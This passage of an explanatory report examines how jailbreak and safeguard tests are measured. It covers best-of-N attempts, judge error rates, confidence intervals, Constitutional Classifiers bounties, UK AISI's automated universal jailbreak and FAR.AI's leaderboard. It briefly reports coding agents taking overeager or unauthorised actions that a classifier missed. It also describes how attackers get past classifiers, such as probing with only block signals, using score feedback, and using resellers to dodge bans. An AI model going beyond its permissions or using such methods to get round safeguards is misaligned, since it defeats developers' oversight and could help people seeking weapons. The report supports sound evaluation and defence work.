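They also reran part of the study on two sizes of Llama 2, with 49 answers per request under every setting. The single-attempt success rate stayed at about 20% under nearly all the settings, but the best-of-49 rate rose as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but gave a small chance to others that had had almost none. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but a small chance on each attempt can add up to a large one over 49 attempts. The improvement in the original paper therefore came largely from combining random settings with many attempts, and the settings alone had little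 effect.

Another study compared 17 jailbreak methods, at about 50 attempts each, with a baseline of plain requests sent once. On Llama 2 7B, the baseline success rate was 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, with very random sampling settings, the rate reached 83%. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, though under a slightly different judge, and most of the others had scored below 60% on this model. Much of the apparent benefit of a sophisticated jailbreak may therefore have come from making 50 attempts.

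The experiment shows that the way failures are counted can change the reported rate. The 83% doesn't measure how dangerous the model was, because many of the 160 "harmful" requests in that study were harmless, such as one asking how paid subscriptions on adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of the ten requests in the political category would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Llama 2 is also an old and small model, so the result is no guide to the safety of current systems.

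Different attempt limits can also reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues tested two jailbreak methods, rewriting and DeepInception, on another small model, Vicuna. With each method's usual settings, rewriting produced up to 25 answers per request and succeeded 64% of the time, while DeepInception produced one answer and succeeded 32% of the time. When both could produce at most five answers, rewriting fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The lower limit also left rewriting with one starting point instead of five, which may have hurt it more than the loss of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

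### How a judge's errors change the rate

In a test with thousands of answers, the judge is usually another model, and its errors have a predictable effect on the reported rate. Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

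expected rate = (TPR × a) + (FPR × (1 − a))

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems, each with a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge classifies 80% of the answers from each system correctly, but its mistakes differ between them. On system A, it recognises 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes, so the expected measured rate is (0.76 × 0.5) + (0.16 × 0.5), or 46%. On system B, the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives an expected measured rate of 60%. A reader would wrongly conclude that A is safer, and knowing that the judge is equally accurate on both systems would not reveal the error.

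Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

False positives matter most when the true success rate is low. If 1% of attacks succeed, and a judge correctly identifies 90% of the successes but also counts 5% of the failed attacks as successes, the expected reported rate is 0.9% + 4.95%, or about 5.9%. Roughly five out of six reported successes would be false positives. A developer with a good safeguard therefore has a strong reason to have people check every reported success, and at low rates there are few enough to check.

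A tester who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%, and the result for system B is the same. But a judge's error rates have to be measured on human-labelled answers like the ones in the test, and few researchers collect those labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 answers. A dedicated safety classifier identified 97% of the real successes, and 84% of the answers it counted as successes were real ones. Three general chat models were also right about most of the answers they counted as successes, but they identified only 6% to 65% of the real ones. For every 100 real successes in these answers, the classifier would count about 117 and the weakest chat model about seven.

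Repeated attempts make false positives more likely, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to these mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed answers, and its errors are independent, then with 50 attempts per goal it will report success for 39.5% of goals even when no attack has worked.

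*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice, using human labels for 6,642 answers to attacks. One attack, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 slightly varied attempts at each request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks according to the judge. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of the judge's positive verdicts that people had confirmed, Best-of-N had the lowest. The paper recommends collecting several apparently successful answers for each request before counting it as a success, rather than stopping at the first.

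The same study found that four widely used judges performed little better than chance. The result has limited scope because the human-labeled sample included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out plain refusals, which are easy to score and make up most of the answers in an ordinary test. The finding is still worrying for anyone comparing attacks, since the flagged answers determine the success rate.

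### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Judges can also differ because they apply different rules. Nguyen and colleagues tested requests translated into languages with little online text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, on three models. A simple check for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a model using a stricter scoring guide, based on how specific and convincing each answer was, counted 2.7%. In 31 of the 50 final Vicuna answers that the researchers examined, the model had only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping.

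The strict judge did not always report the lowest rate. For DeepInception, it reported a 37% success rate, while a third judge, a trained classifier, found no successes.

Researchers often leave the definition of harm to whoever built the judge model. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on attacking language models to find their weaknesses. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the judge model classified as harmful.

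Wan and colleagues then gave identical answers to eight judges. The answers came from one attack, GCG, on two models, with 520 requests for each. One of the researchers labelled all 1,040 answers for comparison and found 48 successes. These are the results for that person and five of the judges:

| Judge | Success rate on Llama 2 | Success rate on Llama 3 | Successes missed | Failures counted as successes |
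|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Check for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o with written criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

Across all eight judges, the rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Llama 2 was the weaker model according to the HarmBench classifier, but Llama 3 was weaker according to OpenAI Moderation. The human labels showed little difference between the two models. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, the OpenAI Moderation result was still statistically significant, but the HarmBench result was not.

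Both judges measured something slightly different from what a reader would assume. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successes on Llama 3, 14 of which were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation, which looks only at the answer, flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the human had counted as failures. Of these, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

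Some of the disagreement came from the cutoff for counting an answer as a success, not from error or the definition of harm. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting every answer rated 3 or above gave a success rate of 4.6%, and counting only those rated 5, as some papers do, gave 1.3%.

The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because one person assigned them using one set of rules. For weapons or hacking, that person counted any answer that offered steps towards the goal as a successful attack, even if the steps wouldn't work. For fake news, the answer had to be believable enough to do harm, so an obvious joke counted as a failed attack. Another researcher could reasonably set different criteria.

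Large differences in success rate are more likely to hold when the judge changes. Wan and colleagues also tested a much stronger attack, which alters the model itself so that it stops refusing. All eight judges put its success rate between 66% and 97%, far above GCG's. The choice of judge could therefore change which of two similar models looked safer, but not which attack was stronger. This isn't guaranteed, especially when one judge looks only for refusals, as the 96.0% and 2.7% for translated requests show. The problem mostly disappears when a program can check whether the harm occurred, as in Jain and colleagues' contests, where the defending model either revealed the code or didn't.

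### How much a small sample can tell

Even with an agreed criterion and a perfect judge, a small test gives only a rough estimate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated samples. These are the intervals for several results on auto mode, calculated by the Wilson method, which Wan and colleagues also use and which works reasonably well for small samples:

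| Result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 9 of 52 overeager actions missed | 17% | 9% to 30% |
| Anthropic: 116 of 1,053 planted commands missed | 11% | 9% to 13% |
| Ji and colleagues: 115 of 142 unauthorised actions missed | 81% | 74% to 87% |
| Rehberger: 3 of 5 runs of one version of an attack succeeded | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| Rehberger: 10 of 15 runs of all three versions succeeded | 67% | 42% to 85% |

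The 11% lies inside the interval for the 17%, so the 52 actions are too few to show a difference between the two rates. Chance can't explain the gap between 17% and 81%, because their intervals are far apart. The interval for Ji and colleagues' result should be somewhat wider than in the table, since several of the 142 actions could come from one session and actions from the same session tend to be similar. But it would have to be far wider to reach 30%.

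Testers can create as many artificial cases as they like, but they can collect real ones only when an agent attempts something dangerous. The 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 artificial data thefts has an interval of about 4% to 7%. It is more precise than the 17% figure, but it applies only to artificial data thefts.

Rehberger's five runs are enough to conclude that the attack was not a fluke, but too few to tell whether it works a third of the time or four times out of five. Combining all 15 runs narrows the range of plausible success rates, but requires assuming that the three versions are equally effective.

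### When no attack succeeds

None of the 720 attempts in the Trajectory Labs test succeeded, but the true success rate could still be above zero. One way to set an upper limit is to find the highest rate at which 720 failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time. Using the formula for repeated attempts again, we solve (1 − p)^720 = 0.05 and get p of about 0.4%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation.

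That calculation assumes 720 independent runs, but the test consisted of 72 scenarios run ten times each. If an injection fails on the first run because the model easily recognises it, it will probably fail on the other nine, so the repeats add little information. In the extreme case, where all ten runs of a scenario always gave the same result, the test would amount to 72 trials and the upper limit would be about 4%.

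The correct upper limit for the population of scenarios that these 72 represent is between 0.4% and 4%. Because no run succeeded, the results can't show how similar the ten runs of a scenario were to one another, so 4% is the safer figure. Lowering it would require more scenarios rather than more runs of the same ones.

Testers need many trials to show that attacks rarely succeed. For example, to support a claim that fewer than one attack in a thousand succeeds, they would need about 3,000 independent attempts with no successes.

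None of these intervals covers attacks that are absent from the set. An interval describes how much the result might have changed with another sample from the same source. If every scenario came from one family of attacks, a thousand more from that family would narrow the interval but provide no information about other families. An upper limit of 4% for the Trajectory Labs test is compatible with a lower limit of 23% for Rehberger's attack because the 4% applies to an average over scenarios like the 72 tested, while the 23% applies to one attack that Rehberger had already found to work.

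### One working attack is not a rate

People often attack a system only to find out whether it can fail, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof". A single confirmed success refutes a claim that something is impossible, regardless of how many attempts failed before it, whether the attacker chose the easiest target, or whether the success can be repeated on another model.

For example, Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending a user's code or secrets outside, even if the user asks for it. One verified approval would show that the classifier does not always work as designed, even if its miss rate on a thousand other cases was very low. No sampling or confidence interval would be needed to show this.

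A single success can't refute a claim that an attack works less than 1% of the time, because a rate below 1% still allows some successes. It also isn't enough to estimate the rate, which would require the number of attempts, including abandoned ones, and some reason to think those attempts resembled the attacks users will face.

A long run of failed attacks can put an upper limit on the success rate of the kinds of attack tested, but it cannot prove that no successful attack exists.

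## Measuring the effort an attacker needs

Someone using a chatbot to help make a chemical weapon would need answers to many questions, so an attack that occasionally gets one answer is of limited use. A universal jailbreak is much more useful because the same method works on most questions in that field. For safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse, testers increasingly report how much effort they needed to find a universal jailbreak, alongside or instead of a success rate.

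*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks. People without scientific training can't check the model's answers, so they need a method that reliably produces detailed and correct ones. They also need help with most of the steps, because a gap anywhere in a long process could stop them.

A success rate is a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs. Suppose two safeguards each let through 1% of attempts. Against the first, every success is a fluke that works on one question. Against the second, one attempt in a hundred is a method that works on every question. The attacker can reuse that method, so the second safeguard is useless as soon as somebody finds it.

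### What hours, queries and dollars measure

Hours measure the attacker's labour. The number needed depends heavily on who is working, and the total hours a group spends differ from the time one successful person needed.

The query count is the number of times the attacker has to send something to the system. Each query gives the developer a chance to notice the attack and ban the account, so an attack that needs half a million queries may be impractical for an ordinary customer even if it is cheap.

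Dollar figures usually include only the price of the queries. They leave out wages and the cost of building the attacker's tools, which can be much larger. The effort an attack needs can therefore look small or large depending on the unit.

### Anthropic's first results

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a model generates from written rules about allowed and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could stop it partway through.

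Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The testers had to find one method for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimated from usage logs that the testers spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten answers with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. When the researchers required about the same detail as the unprotected model, nobody got more than six.

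One submission seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced it to a bug that let the model keep writing briefly after the classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count it against the classifiers. That is reasonable in a component test, but an end-to-end test would have counted it as a successful attack.

The prototype also refused many harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version, aimed at chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks. The model refused 14% of these attacks without the classifiers and more than 95% with them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports the same result as a fall in the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 4.4% describes this later version, which nobody in the study attacked for thousands of hours. That effort went into attacking the prototype, though readers often take both figures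 to describe one system.

### Why the number of successful jailbreaks varies

Different sources report zero, one or four full successes against the first generation of these classifiers. The prototype test officially had none. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* refers to one full success in more than 3,700 hours of human attacks, and Anthropic mentions one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding flaws. Because each reports a success, both probably refer to the same later challenge.

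The four come from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes further tests of the first design and three successors. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions and could earn up to $25,000 or $35,000, depending on the campaign. The researchers counted an attack as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it answered at least six of the questions with half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. A full success had to answer all eight.

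| System | Reported effort | High-risk vulnerabilities | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | About 4,720 hours | – | 0 |
| First generation, later challenge | Over 3,700 hours | – | 1 |
| First generation, further tests | 695,000 queries | 13 | 4 |
| Single classifier for questions and answers | 226,000 queries | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 queries | 5 | 0 |
| Production version | 198,000 queries, 1,736 hours | 1 | 0 |

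The zero for the two-stage classifier covers only the bounty. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for this system, but needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### How much better the production version is

The production version first screens every conversation with a check of the model's internal activity that takes little computation. It sends suspicious conversations to a larger classifier that evaluates the question and answer together, which makes coded answers easier to recognise. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

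Its rate of high-risk vulnerabilities was also the lowest, at 0.005 per thousand queries against 0.019 for the first design, but the 0.005 is based on a single vulnerability. At the first design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and testers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. They would find no full success about a third of the time. These calculations treat queries as independent and the first design's rates as exact, so the uncertainty is larger than they suggest.

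The result is more impressive than it looks from those numbers, because Anthropic also gave the later testers sample questions with their scoring guides and increased the rewards for universal jailbreaks. Both changes should have made a full success more likely. The production version is probably more robust than the first, but we can't tell how much from the bounty alone.

The person who found the production version's one high-risk vulnerability reported 30 hours of work, while all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736. The 30 hours is more relevant to how quickly a talented attacker might succeed, and the 1,736 to how much work a group of mixed ability might need. For the first design, the four full successes took 27 hours each on average, but a typical tester might not succeed in that time, because the average leaves out everyone who gave up.

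### UK AISI's automated attack

In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and against the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. The method had access only to whether the classifier blocked each input, not to the confidence scores that made some of the adaptive attacks on published defences easier.

| | Constitutional Classifiers | OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 |
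|---|---|---|
| Queries | About 660,000 | About 800,000 |
| Cost | About $330 | About $210 |
| Average score on new harmful questions | 25.5%, or 68% with basic changes to the prompt | 75.6% |
| Average best score in 50 tries per question | 39.9%, or 80.4% with those changes | 94.3% |

The scores measure how many of the expected technical details the answers contained, so they aren't success rates. Without the attack, the average score against Constitutional Classifiers was 0%. Anthropic confirmed that the attack's result would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. The testers also added a basic jailbreak that a person had already found, to get past the models' own refusals. UK AISI describes this step as much easier than beating the classifiers.

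The $330 spent on queries is a small part of what the attack cost. UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help. If that researcher worked four 40-hour weeks at $100 an hour (both invented figures), the labour would cost $16,000, nearly 50 times as much as the queries.

The automated attack did not use queries efficiently either. In the tests by Cunningham and colleagues, people found four full successes against the first design in 695,000 queries, or one per 174,000. UK AISI's automated attack used almost four times as many queries per success, though not necessarily against the same version. Its advantage was that each query cost about a twentieth of a cent and nobody had to write it.

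UK AISI also used accounts that were exempt from bans, and says an ordinary account would probably have been banned after repeated flags. It recommends that developers look for suspicious patterns across many queries instead of judging each one separately. Bans may be a weaker obstacle than this suggests. Adam Gleave, chief executive of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, said in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that resellers make it cheap to get around bans.

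Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled people, who would struggle to build such a program, so UK AISI's result is consistent with the claim that most people would fail. But the result also shows that a universal jailbreak can take a person less than the days of work one might infer from the bounties, at least once somebody has built the tool. Both companies developed countermeasures before UK AISI published its results.

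### From minutes to hours

UK AISI has also compared how long its own team needed to find a universal jailbreak in successive generations of models. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, which describes the institute's first report on AI trends. Every system the institute tested was still vulnerable.

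In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, Davies said his team at UK AISI needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later, about 40 times as long.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". In his example, the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes excludes the time somebody else spent inventing that attack, while the seven hours probably includes more new work. But the team also gained experience and tools between the two tests, which would shorten the second time. The comparison is good evidence that the newer model resisted a larger share of the attacks the team already knew, but the factor of 40 doesn't measure how much stronger the safeguard became.

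The time also depends on the subject. For one model, the team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies attributes the difference to the work developers have put into particular risks rather than to the models' general ability. The time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours among different companies' latest models.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four models

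Most of these tests cover one company's safeguards at a time. In July 2026, FAR.AI published its AI Security Leaderboard, which tested four companies' models with the same attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and one experienced tester put together another 500. The attacks could include fixed follow-up messages but could not adapt to the model's answers.

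The researchers had 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Because testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on 24 others, and if it worked on at least half of the 24, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's requests.

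| Model | Universal, out of 1,000 random attacks | Universal, out of 500 expert attacks | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 (estimated) |

The difference between the top two rows and the bottom two is far too large to be chance. It also fits the results for the earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which had no universal jailbreaks either. The test conditions were nearly identical. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran with less reasoning in the first stage, but Timm and colleagues expect that to make a model easier to break, so it can't explain their better results.

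*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". But according to the full report, an attack needed to be universal in only one domain to count, and none was universal in biology against Grok 4.5. Most jailbreaks from the random search worked in a single domain.

Testing found no universal jailbreak in biology for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which fits UK AISI's experience that developers have protected this subject best. But errors by the automatic judges may have contributed to this result. On 600 answers that humans also labeled, the judges counted 2.3% of failures as successes and missed 23.6% of successes overall, 33% in biology and 11% in cyber. If they missed a third of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67% and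 fall short of the 75% threshold. The judges can't have missed that many for every attack, because ten expert attacks passed the threshold in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreak in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber.

The leaderboard also doesn't measure how many harmless requests each model blocks. When the researchers sent 360 harmful requests without a jailbreak, Claude Fable 5's system rejected all of them before the model wrote anything. But at launch, its safety margin was so wide that it also caught almost every harmless biology question.

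### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 are averages. The researchers divided what they spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what a single attacker would spend on finding one and confirming that it works reliably. These are three estimates from the same data for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain:

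| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Total spending divided by jailbreaks found | $24 |
| Attacker tries each candidate briefly, then fully tests the promising ones | $206 |
| Attacker fully tests every candidate | $954 |

The highest estimate is 40 times the lowest for the same model, attacks and answers. The four models ranked in the same order under every method, so the figures are better for ranking safeguards than for predicting what an attacker would pay. FAR.AI gives a similar warning. The costs assume that the attacker already has the toolkit, so they exclude the work of building it.

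The $14,200 figure for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a different calculation, because the search found no universal jailbreaks and its cost couldn't be divided by the number of successes. As with the 720 failed attempts on auto mode, the calculation starts from an upper limit on the success rate. At that rate, the search would have found three universal jailbreaks on average. The calculation then uses that rate to estimate the average cost of finding one.

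This means $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker could pay much less. Even at the assumed rate, an attacker would have about a 63% chance of finding a universal jailbreak before spending the average amount. The report gives the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain with no universal jailbreak, so readers can't use it to tell whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger.

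A larger search might still find a working jailbreak. The building blocks can form more than 100 million different attacks, and the random search tried 1,000 of them and found none that worked. That result is compatible with up to about 0.3% of all the possible attacks working, which would be 300,000 jailbreaks.

The limit also applies only to this method of searching. UK AISI's program spent $330 on queries to break an earlier Anthropic safeguard. The two results are compatible because UK AISI's program adapted to each response, while FAR.AI's attacks did not. Gleave said FAR.AI intended its test as a minimum that every model should pass, not as the hardest test possible. He estimated that a determined expert would need weeks to break the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

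These results are for models available in July 2026. For newer models, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For chemical misuse, the rate is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November. These rates can't be converted into the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, because they don't show whether one method would work on most requests.

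### How skill and shared knowledge change the effort

FAR.AI's results show how much the attacker's skill matters. On Grok 4.5, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal, compared with 77% of those the expert assembled from the same building blocks. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. An expert with the toolkit would therefore need to try far fewer candidates than the $58 and $278 figures are based on, although those figures leave out the expert's pay.

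Attackers also need much less effort once somebody shares a working method. *Security Stress Test* (2026), another FAR.AI study, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. Developing that jailbreak may have been hard, but later attackers could copy it. Hours to a first success are therefore a reasonable guide to how long a safeguard might hold against a new attacker working alone, but they don't show how well it will hold after a method leaks.

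Developers can sometimes raise the effort again by blocking a known method, as Anthropic and OpenAI tried to do after UK AISI's warning. None of the three units measures how long a jailbreak remains useful, which depends on whether the developer learns of it and how quickly the developer responds.

A jailbreak can also make the model less capable, so a successful attacker may get worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions with two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models become more capable, so it would be unsafe to assume that a successful attacker will get bad advice. They did not check whether the harmful answers in their own test were correct.

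### Public claims to have broken a top model

Davies pointed out that jailbreaking looks easy on social media and hard in some companies' papers. Both impressions can be accurate. Someone who posts an offensive answer has shown that the model can fail on that request, but the developer may have put most of its effort into blocking help with biological weapons. The post usually can't be compared with the results above unless it states how many requests the method worked on and how much effort it took to find the method.

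A dispute in June 2026 shows how much the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks can matter. After a reported jailbreak, the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models. According to F5 (2026), a security company, Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and of a kind that affects every deployed model. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days. Anthropic then added a classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests but also stops some legitimate coding requests.

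FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 two weeks later neither confirms nor refutes the reported jailbreak, because a model can have many narrow jailbreaks and no known universal one. The 99% rate also covers one known technique, so it doesn't show how much effort a new technique would take.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for jailbreak reports. The scale would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

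## Who runs the test, with what access, and what gets published

Developers choose which tests to commission and usually have a say in which results are published. Outside researchers choose which of their own attacks to write up. If developers favour reassuring results and outsiders favour successful attacks, their published failure rates will differ even when both groups run the same tests.

If ten teams each test the same safeguard on 100 dangerous cases, and its true miss rate is 10%, chance alone will make the lowest result about 6% on average and the highest about 15%. If a developer published only the lowest and an outsider only the highest, their results would differ by nine percentage points even though the tests were equally good. The gap between 17% and 81% is far too large to arise this way. Selective publication can have a bigger effect when the tests use different cases or attacks,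 because choosing which test to publish then also means choosing what to measure.

### Evidence of selection on each side

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a developer gives an outside assessor non-public information, a private contract usually sets the terms. It also reports that the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. Developers can therefore hold back bad results, but this doesn't show how often they do. There appears to be no public list of commissioned safeguard tests, so outsiders can't compare what the companies commissioned with what they published.

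Sometimes even the assessor learns little about the developer's unpublished results. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mentions a case in which OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

The August announcement about auto mode is consistent with selective publication. In it, Anthropic says that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested, and describes three incidents inside the company that auto mode stopped but none that it missed. But developers don't suppress every unfavourable result. Anthropic had already published the 17% miss rate in March, with examples of the misses, and its researchers reported four full jailbreaks of the first Constitutional Classifiers.

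Outside researchers have the opposite incentive, because a working attack attracts attention and a failed one rarely does. Researchers published at least two attacks on auto mode in August 2026, including Rehberger's. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) describes another and reports that the classifier allowed an unsafe action in 6 of 10 trials. Like Rehberger's rates, this one leaves out any attacks that the researcher tried and dropped.

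The number of dropped attacks could be large. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, about 97% of attempts failed. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for researchers working alone, so the size of this bias is also unknown. It doesn't affect all outside work equally, because a planned comparison of several models gives researchers something to publish whatever they find. FAR.AI, for example, reported finding no universal jailbreak for two of the four models on its leaderboard.

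### How much access the tester has

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into levels. They designed the scheme for tests of dangerous capabilities, but it also covers access to safeguards:

| Access | What the tester can do |
|---|---|
| Public product only | Use the released system as a customer would, with its safeguards and usage limits |
| Black-box, before release | Send inputs and read outputs; the developer may also supply a model that doesn't refuse, or turn off the classifiers |
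| Grey-box | Also see how the classifiers respond, see the model's word probabilities, and retrain the model on chosen examples |
| White-box | Also examine the model's internal workings and test the classifiers separately |

How much a developer tells a tester about the design is separate from how much access the tester gets. A developer might let a tester only send inputs, but also disclose the classifier's thresholds and measured error rates.

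Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an arrangement that gave testers from the two government bodies unusually deep access. They received early versions of Constitutional Classifiers, models with different amounts of protection, design documents, records of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong safeguards. The documents helped them focus on likely weak points.

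Seeing the scores helps a tester because a refusal alone doesn't show whether an attempt came closer to succeeding. Suppose a classifier blocks any input that scores above 0.5, and an attacker's first attempt scores 0.95. If a change lowers the score to 0.85, a tester who sees the scores knows that the change helped, while an ordinary user sees only another refusal and may give up on the idea.

The government testers found several universal jailbreaks, one of which led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just patching the flaw. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits the in-depth access. Neither account compares these testers with equally skilled people who lacked that access, so we can't tell how many of the failures the testers would have found without it. Nasr and colleagues made such a comparison for the MELON defence,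 and their search succeeded more often when it had a description of the design.

UK AISI's automated attack on two companies' classifiers worked without deep access. It relied only on whether each input was blocked, but needed more than 600,000 queries per system. A failure rate measured with deep access therefore probably overstates what an ordinary attacker would achieve at first. It is better evidence about a well-funded attacker or about what might happen after a leak. A low rate from testers who had only the public product is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong or the testers may have had too little access to find its weaknesses.

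Time limits have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but usually not to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Over a longer period, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so the released version may differ from the one the evaluators tested.

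### What only the developer can measure

Even white-box access doesn't normally include records of how customers use the product. Without those records, outsiders can't measure how often a safeguard wrongly blocks people across the whole customer base, or how common each type of dangerous action is.

Anthropic also has records of how people set up Claude Code. In its August announcement, it reported that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and that 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. An outsider who tested manual approval with the default settings would therefore overestimate the protection that many users had.

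However, nobody else can check such data. Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions with and without auto mode used only accounts whose users had agreed to this use of their data. Anthropic says its grading model scored auto mode sessions better at every level of severity the company tested. Only Anthropic can find out how the result would change with a different grader or a random sample of sessions.

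### Apollo Research's pilot on auto mode

In 2026, Anthropic worked with Apollo Research on a two-week pilot that combined an outside attack with a repair by the developer. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks along with recommendations.

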